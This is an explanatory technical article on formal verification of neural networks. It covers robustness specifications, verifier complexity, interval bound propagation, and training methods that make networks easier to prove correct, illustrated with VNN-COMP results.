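# Can neural networks designed for formal verification match the most capable AI systems?

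## What verifying a neural network means and why ordinary networks resist it

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers have long applied it to chips and conventional software, and more recently researchers have tried to apply it to neural networks, the trained programs behind image recognition, chatbots and most other current AI. A proof covers every input in a stated set, even an infinite one, while testing covers only the inputs someone thought to try. Such proofs are hard to get for ordinary networks, even ones that are tiny by current standards. One response is to build or train networks differently to make proofs easier. So far this has meant lower accuracy, smaller networks or more computing time. Whether such networks can match the most capable AI systems depends partly on what a proof covers and what counts as a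 match.

### Networks and specifications

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers and outputs another list of numbers. Each layer consists of neurons, which multiply every number from the previous layer by a weight, add the results and a constant, and apply a fixed function to the sum. Training sets the weights and constants, which together are the network's parameters. The most important fixed function in verification is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so a ReLU neuron is either on or off. In an image classifier, the inputs are pixel brightnesses, the outputs are scores for the possible categories, and the highest score gives the answer.

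Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, has an example small enough to check by hand. Three ReLU neurons feed one output:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

The last two terms always add up to x₂, and the first adds the amount, if any, by which x₁ exceeds x₂, so this network computes the larger of its two inputs. For 3 and 5 it gives 0 + 5 − 0 = 5. Bollig then keeps the same structure but changes the weights to values such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03. The new network turns (3, 2) into 3.049, (4, 9) into 9.026 and (4, 93) into 92.79. It seems to approximate the maximum, but these examples don't establish how large its errors can be or which inputs cause them. Trained networks resemble this second network, but with millions of weights instead of nine.

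A specification makes that question precise. It defines a set of inputs and a condition the output must meet for all of them, for instance that for all x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 10, the output stays within 0.1 of the larger input. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote ten specifications for a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its 45 networks take in the positions, courses and speeds of two aircraft and score five possible advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. One specification requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 whenever the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the drone is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. Specifications for other systems can require that changing only an applicant's gender never changes a loan decision,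 as a test of fairness, or that a small network always agrees with the large one it replaces.

The most common kind, though, is local robustness. In the early 2010s researchers discovered that changes too small to see can flip the answer of an image classifier, and much of verification has been about ruling this out. For an image x₀ with correct label y₀, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, state the requirement as:

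argmaxⱼ f(x′)ⱼ = y₀ for every x′ with ‖x′ − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε

In words, the correct label must keep the highest score for every image x′ that differs from x₀ by at most ε, called the perturbation radius. The double bars with the ∞ sign denote the ℓ∞ norm. A norm measures the size of a change, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

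Certified results in the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms are not directly comparable, even when the radii look similar. Screens usually show 256 brightness levels, numbered 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 lets every value in an image change by up to two levels. On a small colour image with 3,072 values, changing all of them by two levels produces an ℓ2 change of about 0.43. An ℓ2 radius of 0.43 would also allow a single value to change by about 111 levels if the others stayed the same.

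### Certificates and what they measure

A certificate is a proof, computed for a given network and input, that a specification holds. A verifier is a program that searches for a certificate. Given enough time, a complete verifier finds either a proof or a counterexample for every query. An incomplete verifier is faster but may return "unknown". Some designs need no separate verifier because the network's sensitivity has a known bound, so the gap between the two highest scores directly gives a safe radius.

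Researchers report three accuracy figures, and it is easy to confuse them:

- Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly.
- Empirical robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest known attacks, that is, programs that search for a harmful perturbation.
- Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a proof of stability exists within the stated radius.

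True robust accuracy lies between the certified and empirical figures. Attacks can miss harmful perturbations, so the empirical figure may be too high. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) describe in *Lipschitz Thinking* how defences repeatedly looked strong against known attacks, then weakened when someone built or tuned a better attack. Certified accuracy may be too low, because a verifier can run out of time or precision on an input that is safe.

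A recent example shows the size of that second error. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on the annual contest for verifiers, lists two networks that the benchmark's proposer trained to be easy to verify on CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The wider network has higher clean accuracy than the narrower one (85.37% against 83.54%) but lower certified accuracy (60.28% against 66.04%). However, the verifier reached its 1,000-second limit on 14.33% of the test images for the wider network, against 6.58% for the narrower one. If all those unfinished queries had ended in proofs, the wider network would have had the higher certified accuracy, at 74.61% against 72.62%, so these results don't settle which network is more robust.

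Four sets of labelled images supply most of the measurements in this field:

| Dataset | Images | Values per image | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, grey, 28 × 28 pixels | 784 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 10 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Colour photographs of many kinds of object, 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 200 |
| ImageNet | Larger photographs, usually cropped to 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 1,000 |

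Most certificates, then, cover only small changes to an input, which falls far short of showing that a network behaves safely. Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable. If the network is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees that it is also wrong about slightly altered versions of that image. Proving correctness would require a formal specification, and Bollig observes that a formal definition of which pictures show a dog would be extraordinarily hard to write, and that anyone who had one would probably no longer need the network. "Does not help with a bioweapon" or "does not deceive its user" is even harder to define. One VNN-COMP benchmark, safeNLP, does deal with chatbots, including questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. However, a language model first turns each sentence into a short list of numbers,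 and the proofs cover only the classifier of about 4,000 parameters that sorts those lists, not the language model.

### What "competitive" could mean

People use three standards to judge whether a provable network matches an ordinary one, and a network can meet one while failing another. The narrowest, and the easiest to check, is that the provable network classifies the same share of test images correctly as an ordinary network with the same number of parameters.

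The standard of equal accuracy at equal compute lets networks differ in size but holds the total amount of calculation fixed. A provable network that must be ten times larger to reach the same accuracy fails this standard. The total should also include the compute used for verification, at least where users want a new proof for each input. In the Ladner and colleagues report, 2,994 of 60,000 queries on six small image networks reached the 1,000-second limit, using more than 800 hours of verifier time without producing an answer.

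Equal usefulness at the frontier would mean that a provable system could replace the models of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI, in work such as writing software or doing research. No image benchmark measures this. A provable design could match ordinary networks on CIFAR-10, including in size and compute, and still have no working counterpart for language. Usefulness at the frontier is the standard that matters when deciding whether to require guarantees from frontier developers, and results from image classifiers are only indirect evidence of it.

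### Why exact verification is hard

When each neuron is fixed as on or off, a ReLU network is a linear function, and linear programming can efficiently check any linear specification. But a network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 such neurons, so it has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Katz and colleagues built a solver that avoids most of these cases, because many neurons don't matter for a given query. For the rest, the solver tries "on" or "off" and sometimes has to backtrack.

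They also gave a reason to think that no trick will remove the difficulty altogether. Deciding whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs is an NP-complete problem. In verification, the output constraints describe a violation, so a "yes" means that the specification fails. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Here the evidence is the offending input, which can be checked by running it through the network. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class because a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP, and nobody has found one.

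The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. Each clause of the puzzle lists three statements, and the task is to make at least one statement true in every clause. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 when at least one of a, b and c is true, and 0 when none is. A few extra neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. The network computes this expression for each clause and adds up the results. Some input makes the total equal the number of clauses exactly when the puzzle has a solution. An exact verifier that was always fast would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

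Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in the original argument, including a missing limit on how many digits the offending input might need. They repaired the gaps, confirmed the result, and showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness even for networks with four neurons per layer and one input between 0 and 1. A certificate must show that no violation exists, which *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes is the coNP-complete counterpart. This is arguably worse, because a single input is enough to show a violation, but there may, as far as anyone knows, be no short proof that none exists.

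NP-completeness concerns the worst case. It implies that some networks defeat any fast exact method (unless all of NP is easy), but it leaves open whether the networks people actually train are among them. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proved that under a standard assumption, no exact verifier is fast on average for every possible starting network, even after a little random noise is added to the weights. This rules out the hope that the hard cases depend on finely balanced weights that noise would disrupt. But Soltanalian says explicitly that the theorem does not show typical trained networks to be hard. More encouragingly, Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed bound, however many inputs the network has, so the difficulty comes from the neurons' on/off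 choices.

Verifiers have improved greatly on small networks. Some ACAS Xu queries originally ran for days, and the 2026 contest allowed 116 seconds for each. Size remains the problem. Large language models have many billions of parameters, while the contest's Tiny ImageNet network has 3.6 million. The contest's two vision transformers, image networks with the architecture behind language models, have only 68,000 to 76,000, because the team that proposed them cut layers and attention heads to make verification possible. Some of the other networks are far larger, but two of the biggest, with 67 and 68 million parameters, take only two and five inputs. For the largest, an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters, the contest posed only 18 queries, some of which let just a single pixel change.

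### A true property that a cheap method cannot prove

Incomplete verifiers avoid the explosion of cases by computing approximate bounds. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which gives every neuron a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. A few rules carry the bounds through the network. Adding [c, d] to [a, b] gives [a + c, b + d], subtracting it gives [a − d, b − c], and ReLU applies to both ends. This takes little more computation than running the network, and the final interval contains every output the network can produce, though it may also contain some that it can't.

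Consider this network for x between 0 and 1:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x)

Neither neuron receives a negative number here, so f(x) = (x + 1) − x = 1 for every permitted x, and the specification "the output is at least 0.5" is true. Interval arithmetic puts the first neuron in [1, 2] and the second in [0, 1], so the subtraction gives [1 − 1, 2 − 0] = [0, 2]. Because the lower bound of 0 is below 0.5, the verifier has to return "unknown".

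The bound of 0 would require x to be 0 in the first neuron and 1 in the second at the same time. Interval arithmetic does not track that both neurons share one input. *ReluDiff* (2020) gives a more extreme example. For x between −1 and 1, the difference 2.1x − 2x stays within [−0.1, 0.1], but interval arithmetic returns [−4.1, 4.1], which is 41 times too wide. Such errors can build up from layer to layer. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) reports that for normally trained networks, only a small percentage of the images that withstand attack can also be verified.

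A designer can respond by improving the verifier. One that carries formulas along with the bounds would cancel the two x's and find the answer 1 at once. Another option is to cut the input range in two. On [0, 0.5] the intervals are [1, 1.5] and [0, 0.5], and their difference is [0.5, 1.5]. The other half gives the same result, which proves the specification. Most complete verifiers use this method, called branch and bound, which splits a query into cases until the bounds are tight enough. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) notes that it takes an exponential amount of computation in the worst case. Halving every input of a CIFAR-10 image would make 2³⁰⁷² cases, so verifiers for large ReLU networks often split on the state of a neuron instead. Better engineering still helps, and it is getting easier. A verifier that a team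 at Stony Brook University produced in two months with an AI coding agent took second place in the 2026 contest.

The other response is to change the network. ReLU(0·x + 1) also outputs 1 for every x, and interval arithmetic returns exactly [1, 1]. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) gives a less trivial pair. Both networks compute the same function, a line that falls from 1 to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1, so no test of their outputs could tell them apart. Interval arithmetic returns [0, 1.5] for one and the exact range, [0, 1], for the other, so this quick calculation proves that the output never exceeds 1 only for the second network.

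So a network that is easy to verify can, in principle, perform as well as one that is hard to verify. But such a network still has to be found through training, and Kaulen and colleagues note that networks trained to make proofs easier generally perform far worse on clean data than conventionally trained ones.

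## Reducing the number of neurons a verifier must split

Exact verification is slow when a verifier must try both the on and off states of many neurons. It has to do this only for neurons that some permitted inputs turn on and others turn off. An early method for making networks easier to verify trained them to have fewer such neurons. This speeds up proofs, but past a certain point the network becomes too simple for its task.

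### How a verifier handles a neuron that can switch

Before splitting any neurons into cases, a verifier looks at the weighted sum z that each neuron feeds into its ReLU. It computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on z that hold for all permitted inputs. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always on and outputs z. If u is at most 0, the neuron is always off and outputs 0. In either case the neuron is stable, and the verifier can treat it as a linear formula. If l is negative and u is positive, the verifier has to treat the neuron as unstable and allow for both states.

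Twenty unstable neurons allow up to 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 on/off patterns. At a thousandth of a second per pattern, checking them all would take about 17 minutes. With thirty unstable neurons, it would take about 12 days. The total number of neurons matters much less. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues point out in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) that a network with 1,000 neurons, 100 of them unstable, will probably be much easier to verify than one with 200 neurons, all unstable.

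One way to search the patterns is to write the query as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an unstable neuron with output y, the verifier adds a variable a that is 1 for "on" and 0 for "off":

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y to equal z. If a = 0, the first and third force y to be 0. A general-purpose solver then looks for an input that violates the specification. Stable neurons need no such 0-or-1 variable, so the number of unstable neurons determines how many combinations of values the solver faces, as *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) notes.

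These solvers use branch and bound internally, and specialized verifiers apply it directly to the neurons. Suppose that x lies between −1 and 1 and the specification says that this network's output is always positive:

f(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

Both neurons are unstable. Interval arithmetic puts each ReLU in [0, 1] and the output in [−0.5, 1.5], which is too wide to prove the specification. The verifier then splits on the first neuron. If that neuron is on, x is at least 0, so the second neuron must be off and the output lies in [0.5, 1.5]. If the first neuron is off, its output is 0 and the second neuron's output lies in [0, 1], which gives the same range. The proof therefore needs only two cases, although two neurons have four on/off patterns. In larger networks, once the bounds on a branch prove the specification, the verifier skips every case below it. Tighter bounds let it skip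 more cases.

### Training neurons to stay on or off

Training adjusts a network's weights to minimize a number called the loss, which normally measures its errors. Xiao and colleagues added a penalty to the loss for every neuron:

−tanh(1 + l·u)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The product l·u is negative only when the bounds lie on opposite sides of zero, meaning the neuron is unstable. With l = −1 and u = 2, the penalty is −tanh(−1), or about 0.76. With l = 1 and u = 2, it is −tanh(3), or about −0.995. Training can therefore lower the loss by pushing both bounds to the same side of zero, which fixes the neuron on or off for that input and all its permitted perturbations. Multiplying the signs of l and u would identify stable neurons exactly, but the result is flat except for sudden jumps, so it has no slope to guide changes to the weights. The tanh version has a slope, but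 it is nearly flat when l·u is far below −1, so the penalty acts mostly on neurons that are already fairly close to stable.

Since the bounds have to be recomputed throughout training, Xiao and colleagues used interval arithmetic, which is fast but overestimates how many neurons are unstable. In the last hidden layer of one MNIST network, its basic form classified 33.5 neurons per image as unstable, while the exact verifier found 14.7. Interval arithmetic never misses an unstable neuron, but it makes the penalty restrict some neurons that were already stable.

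They also made the weights sparser, meaning that more of them are zero. ℓ1 regularization adds the sum of the weights' absolute values, times a small factor, to the loss. This penalty pushes small weights toward zero as strongly as large ones, so weights that contribute little end up at or near zero. Small-weight pruning then sets every weight with an absolute value below 0.001 to zero. Fewer nonzero weights mean fewer variables and shorter constraints for the solver. Smaller weights also make neurons more likely to be stable. If no input value can change by more than ε, a weighted sum in the first layer can change by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so smaller weights narrow the range from l to u and make it less likely to include zero.

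### What the method gained and what it cost

Xiao and colleagues started from adversarial training, in which a network learns from images that an attack has already altered. They then added one technique at a time. These are the results for MNIST digits at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1:

| Training | Unstable neurons per image | Average solving time | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
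|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 1,518 | 2,970 s | 19.00% | 99.17% |
| + ℓ1 regularization | 505 | 22 s | 82.17% | 99.00% |
| + small-weight pruning | 503 | 12 s | 89.13% | 98.99% |
| + removal of rarely switching neurons | 278 | 6.4 s | 91.58% | 98.94% |
| + stability penalty | 101 | 0.49 s | 94.33% | 98.68% |

The verifier had an hour per image for the first network, which was tested on only 100 images, and two minutes per image for the others. Most of the speed-up came from ℓ1 regularization, a standard technique not designed for verification. Pruning small weights halved the solving time but hardly changed the number of unstable neurons, so the size of the solver's problem matters too. The stability penalty made solving 13 times faster. In the worst case, having 177 fewer unstable neurons would mean 2¹⁷⁷ times fewer patterns to check, so the solver was evidently already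 skipping nearly all of them.

All this cost only half a percentage point of clean accuracy on MNIST, which is an easy dataset. The penalty was more expensive on CIFAR-10. The arrows in this table lead from networks with every technique except the penalty to networks that also had the penalty:

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Unstable neurons per image | Average solving time | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
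|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 161 → 102 | 11.8 → 2.8 s | 77.99 → 80.68% | 97.75 → 97.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 360 → 234 | 21.8 → 13.5 s | 45.53 → 45.93% | 64.64 → 61.12% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 666 → 54 | 82.9 → 22.3 s | 7.09 → 20.27% | 50.69 → 40.45% |

At the larger CIFAR-10 radius, the penalty made the network easier to verify and nearly tripled certified accuracy, but it may also have made the network less robust. Accuracy under attack fell from 31.28% to 26.78%. Without the penalty, the verifier ran out of time so often that true robust accuracy could be anywhere between 7.09% and 31.28%. With the penalty, the verifier narrowed that range to between 20.27% and 22.74%.

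The solving times also exclude computing bounds and setting up the program, which took an average of 53 seconds per image for the penalized CIFAR-10 network at 2/255. Larger networks were harder to verify even with the penalty. On MNIST at radius 0.3, a larger network withstood slightly more attacks than the small one (93.25% versus 92.05%), but its certified accuracy was 59.60%, compared with 80.68% for the small one. The larger network had about 2.5 times as many unstable neurons, and solving took 13 times as long.

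Even in 2018, a rival network trained directly on provable bounds did better on CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues list it with 68.28% clean accuracy and 53.89% certified accuracy at 2/255, both higher than their own results. But their ideas have lasted as components of other methods. Kaulen and colleagues, for instance, include ℓ1 regularization when they tune newer training methods, because it has proved helpful.

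### Why a network needs neurons that switch

If every neuron is permanently fixed on or off, the whole network is linear, however many layers it has. For example, a network can compute the maximum of two numbers as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂. With the ReLU fixed on, it always returns x₁, and with the ReLU fixed off, it always returns x₂, regardless of which number is larger.

Stability here is less drastic because it applies to one image at a time. A neuron can be on for every permitted version of one photograph and off for every permitted version of another, so a network can be linear around each image and still be nonlinear overall. But this requires that few images lie near the point where the neuron switches. Keeping images away from that point gets harder as the perturbation radius grows, and the easiest way to do it is to train a neuron that never switches. Xiao and colleagues warn that too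 much weight on the penalty can reduce a network's capacity, and suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable neurons than their method leaves.

Later results fit that explanation. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) compares the 2018 penalty with a method that keeps more neurons stable. On one CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, the newer method raised the share of stable neurons from 44.1% to 80.3% and the share of queries proved from 12.0% to 39.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 74.1% to 64.9%. On another network, it raised the share of stable neurons from 80.4% to 91.6%, but clean accuracy fell from 56.0% to 51.8% and the share of queries proved fell from 48.5% to 42.0%.

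### How far complete verifiers reach now

The leading complete verifier is α,β-CROWN, which was developed by a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and has won VNN-COMP every year since 2021. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how it combines fast bounds with branch and bound. Interval arithmetic bounds a neuron with two fixed numbers, while α,β-CROWN uses linear functions of the input. In the example above, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These add up to 1, so the output is at least 0.5, and the proof needs no split. The program makes its bounds as tight as possible, runs on a graphics processor, and uses a mixed-integer solver for some small networks.

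*Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, contributed a technique to α,β-CROWN that can cut the verifier's running time by more than half when it verifies that a controller is stable. In the worst case, however, doubling a verifier's speed lets it handle only one more unstable neuron in the same time.

In the main track of the 2026 contest, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 queries, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It ran on a single cloud machine whose graphics processor had 24 gigabytes of memory. This selection from the results that Ladner and colleagues report shows the range of tasks:

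| Network | Parameters | What the verifier had to prove | Average time limit | Proved / violated / unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Rules for collision advisories | 116 s | 139 / 47 / 0 |
| Power-grid predictors | 4,000–680,000 | Predictions nearly satisfy physical and operating limits | 600 s | 62 / 6 / 1 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Local robustness, CIFAR-10 | 100 s | 123 / 0 / 77 |
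| Residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | Local robustness, CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 100 s | 127 / 33 / 40 |
| Residual network | 3.6 million | Local robustness, Tiny ImageNet | 100 s | 139 / 38 / 23 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | Local robustness, ImageNet, from one pixel to all pixels | 1,200 s | 18 / 0 / 0 |

Other queries concerned whether a larger input always produces a larger output, or whether a drone's controller is stable. The results in the rows depend on more than network size. The team that proposed the transformer queries removed images that were easy to attack or verify, so the 61.5% that α,β-CROWN proved is not a share of ordinary test images. In VGG-16, changing one pixel can switch far fewer neurons than changing all 150,528 input values, so some of those 18 proofs are much easier than one would expect from the parameter count.

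Verifiers still rely heavily on splitting. A deliberately simple verifier in the same contest, which searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits, proved none of the Tiny ImageNet queries, though the proposers had already removed those that basic linear bounds could settle. For one set of queries, the proposers did the opposite of stability training. They took existing networks and made stable neurons unstable without changing what the networks compute. Across that set, which also includes unaltered networks, α,β-CROWN settled all 120 queries and the simple verifier settled 52.

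Transformers pose a further difficulty because their attention layers multiply input-dependent quantities together and apply exponential functions, so a transformer would remain nonlinear even if every ReLU in it were fixed. One verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. However, the benchmark's proposers caution that it may not expose faulty verifiers, since almost none of its queries have known counterexamples. Elsewhere in the contest, ten of ACT's answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

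Frontier developers now rarely publish parameter counts, but OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, about 1,300 times as many as VGG-16 and more than two million times as many as the contest's larger vision transformer. Formal work on language models therefore deals with parts of much smaller ones. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies individual attention layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model whose basic version has 124 million parameters. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Ladner and Althoff proved how closely simpler networks imitate parts of models with up to about 2 billion parameters. Verifiers cannot yet handle a full model of this kind, so Ladner and Althoff checked each layer separately, using a set of inputs built around sampled values instead of bounds carried through from the original text. Their proofs therefore don't combine into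 a guarantee for the whole model.

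## Training with provable bounds and the record of certified accuracy

The stability penalty is an indirect way to get more proofs. The rival network that beat it on CIFAR-10 in 2018 was trained more directly, by lowering a provable upper bound on its worst-case loss. This approach, called certified training, has since produced the highest certified accuracies for ReLU networks in the ℓ∞ norm. Those accuracies have risen a good deal at small perturbation radii but very little at larger ones, and part of the rise came from better tuning rather than better methods.

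### From intervals to a training loss

Most certified training uses interval bound propagation (IBP), which is interval arithmetic carried through a network layer by layer. It is convenient to describe each interval by its centre c and radius r instead of its two ends. For an image, c is the list of pixel values and r is ε for every pixel. An affine layer, which multiplies by a weight matrix W and adds constants b, turns these into

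c′ = Wc + b and r′ = |W|r

where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. A weight of −2 flips an interval and doubles its width, so only the size of the weight affects the radius. ReLU acts on the two ends:

l = ReLU(c − r) and u = ReLU(c + r), so c′ = (u + l)/2 and r′ = (u − l)/2

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, with centres 0.5 and 0.4 and a radius of 0.1 each, and two neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂). Then x₁ − x₂ has centre 0.1 and x₁ + x₂ has centre 0.9, both with radius 0.2. ReLU cuts the interval for h₁ from [−0.1, 0.3] to [0, 0.3] and leaves the interval for h₂ at [0.7, 1.1]. Suppose also that the correct category's score is 2h₂ − h₁ and the only wrong category's score is h₂.

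A proof of robustness must establish that the margin, the correct score minus the wrong one, is always positive. If IBP bounded the two scores separately, the correct score would be at least 1.1 and the wrong one at most 1.1, which only guarantees a margin of at least 0. IBP therefore merges the subtraction into the last layer. The margin is then h₂ − h₁, with centre 0.75 and radius 0.35, so it is at least 0.40, which proves robustness. The true minimum margin is 0.6.

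To get a training loss, IBP puts these worst-case margins into the usual formula for classification, the cross-entropy loss:

loss = ln(1 + Σ e^(−mᵢ))

Here mᵢ is the lower bound on the margin over wrong category i. In the example, the loss is 0.371 for the unperturbed input and 0.437 for the true worst case, and the IBP loss is 0.513. The IBP loss is never below the true worst-case loss, because the formula rises whenever a margin shrinks. Adversarial training can underestimate the worst-case loss, because it uses the most harmful input that an attack has found, and there may be a worse one. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) gives the full IBP calculation for a network of any depth.

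Training on the full radius ε from the start is unstable, so developers usually begin with the ordinary loss and then raise ε from zero over many passes through the data.

### Why the loosest bounds have trained the best networks

IBP gives the loosest bounds of any common method, but it can train networks to higher certified accuracy than methods with tighter bounds. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with several bounding methods and measured certified accuracy at radius 0.3. IBP reached 86.8%. hBox, whose bounds are provably tighter than IBP's on every network, reached 83.7%. CROWN, the linear-bound method that α,β-CROWN builds on, reached only 70.2%.

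They also proved that if training always found the best possible weights, a strictly tighter method would do at least as well. The problem must therefore lie in the search for weights, which follows the slope of the loss. CROWN bounds an unstable ReLU from below with the line y = 0 if the interval for z extends further below zero than above it, and with y = z if it extends further above. Suppose the interval runs from −1 to just under 1. The lower bound at z = −1 is 0, but if a tiny change in the weights pushes the upper end past 1, the bound drops to −1. The slope before such a jump doesn't predict the loss after it. Other methods avoid jumps, but their bounds respond to small weight changes in a strongly nonlinear way, so the slope predicts the loss poorly beyond a very short step. IBP's bounds don't jump, and their response to weight changes isn't strongly nonlinear.

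*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) supports this explanation by showing that tighter bounds become usable for training once the loss is smooth. However, these bounds have not replaced IBP. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) still describe interval bounds as the most effective choice in *CTBENCH*, a library and benchmark for certified training.

### What tight intervals cost

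A network gets a low IBP loss more easily if its intervals are close to exact, and this restricts its weights. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) worked out the restriction for two layers without ReLUs in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*. The exact output radius is |W₂W₁|ε, while IBP computes |W₂||W₁|ε. IBP takes absolute values before positive and negative contributions can cancel, which is why interval arithmetic gave such loose bounds on 2.1x − 2x.

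The two radii agree only if all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. In a network with d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, this leaves only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in the combined weight matrix free to vary, or 19 of 100 when d is ten. For instance, if a classifier with exact intervals treats fur as evidence for both "cat" and "dog", and pointed ears as evidence for "cat", it must also treat pointed ears as evidence for "dog" rather than against it.

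Practical networks don't need exact intervals, so Mao and colleagues measured how close they come using tightness, the exact radius divided by the IBP radius. For 2.1x − 2x, tightness is 1/41. IBP training raised tightness almost to 1. Methods with a weaker interval loss raised it less and had better accuracy. Making networks wider, but not deeper, also raised certified accuracy.

*CTBENCH* shows that near-exact intervals aren't necessary at small radii. At these radii, Mao and colleagues found that the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the lowest tightness, close to zero, because branch and bound can prove what intervals alone cannot. Networks trained for larger radii had much higher tightness, and reducing it did not reliably help. IBP training also switches many neurons off. A neuron that is off for every permitted input helps the proof because its interval has zero width,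 but it contributes nothing to the network's answer. On CIFAR-10, none of the certified methods they tested overcame this problem at the larger radius.

### How later methods reduce the pressure

The main successors to IBP keep its fast-to-compute intervals but change how much those intervals influence training. CROWN-IBP (2020) uses intervals for the hidden layers and the tighter CROWN bounds only for the final output. The tighter bounds help most early in training, so the original version gradually replaces them with plain IBP.

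SABR (2023) uses an attack to find a harmful input within the permitted radius, then uses IBP to bound the loss over a small box around that input instead of the whole region. If the box has a tenth of the original radius, the intervals start out a tenth as wide and accumulate much less error. The result is no longer a true upper bound, since a worse input may lie outside the box. The final certificates are still valid because a verifier checks the finished network over the whole region.

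MTL-IBP (2024) mixes the two kinds of loss:

loss = α × IBP loss + (1 − α) × adversarial loss

With α = 0 this is adversarial training, and with α = 1 it is IBP. The best α depends heavily on the radius. For CIFAR-10, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) used α = 0.004 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. A very small share of IBP is therefore enough to make the network's robustness provable at the smaller radius.

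The newest methods use distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher is an adversarially trained network with the same architecture, which is more accurate than the student but almost impossible to verify. In one of De Palma's CIFAR-10 runs at 2/255, the teacher had 88.23% clean accuracy and the student 81.55%. The verifier certified the teacher on 1.2% of the first 500 test images and the student on 64.4%.

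De Palma's method, CC-DIST, penalizes the distance between the student's and teacher's values just before the last layer, where the student's are a mixture of its values under attack and its interval bounds. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, adding the teacher raised average clean accuracy over six repetitions from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, only clean accuracy clearly improved.

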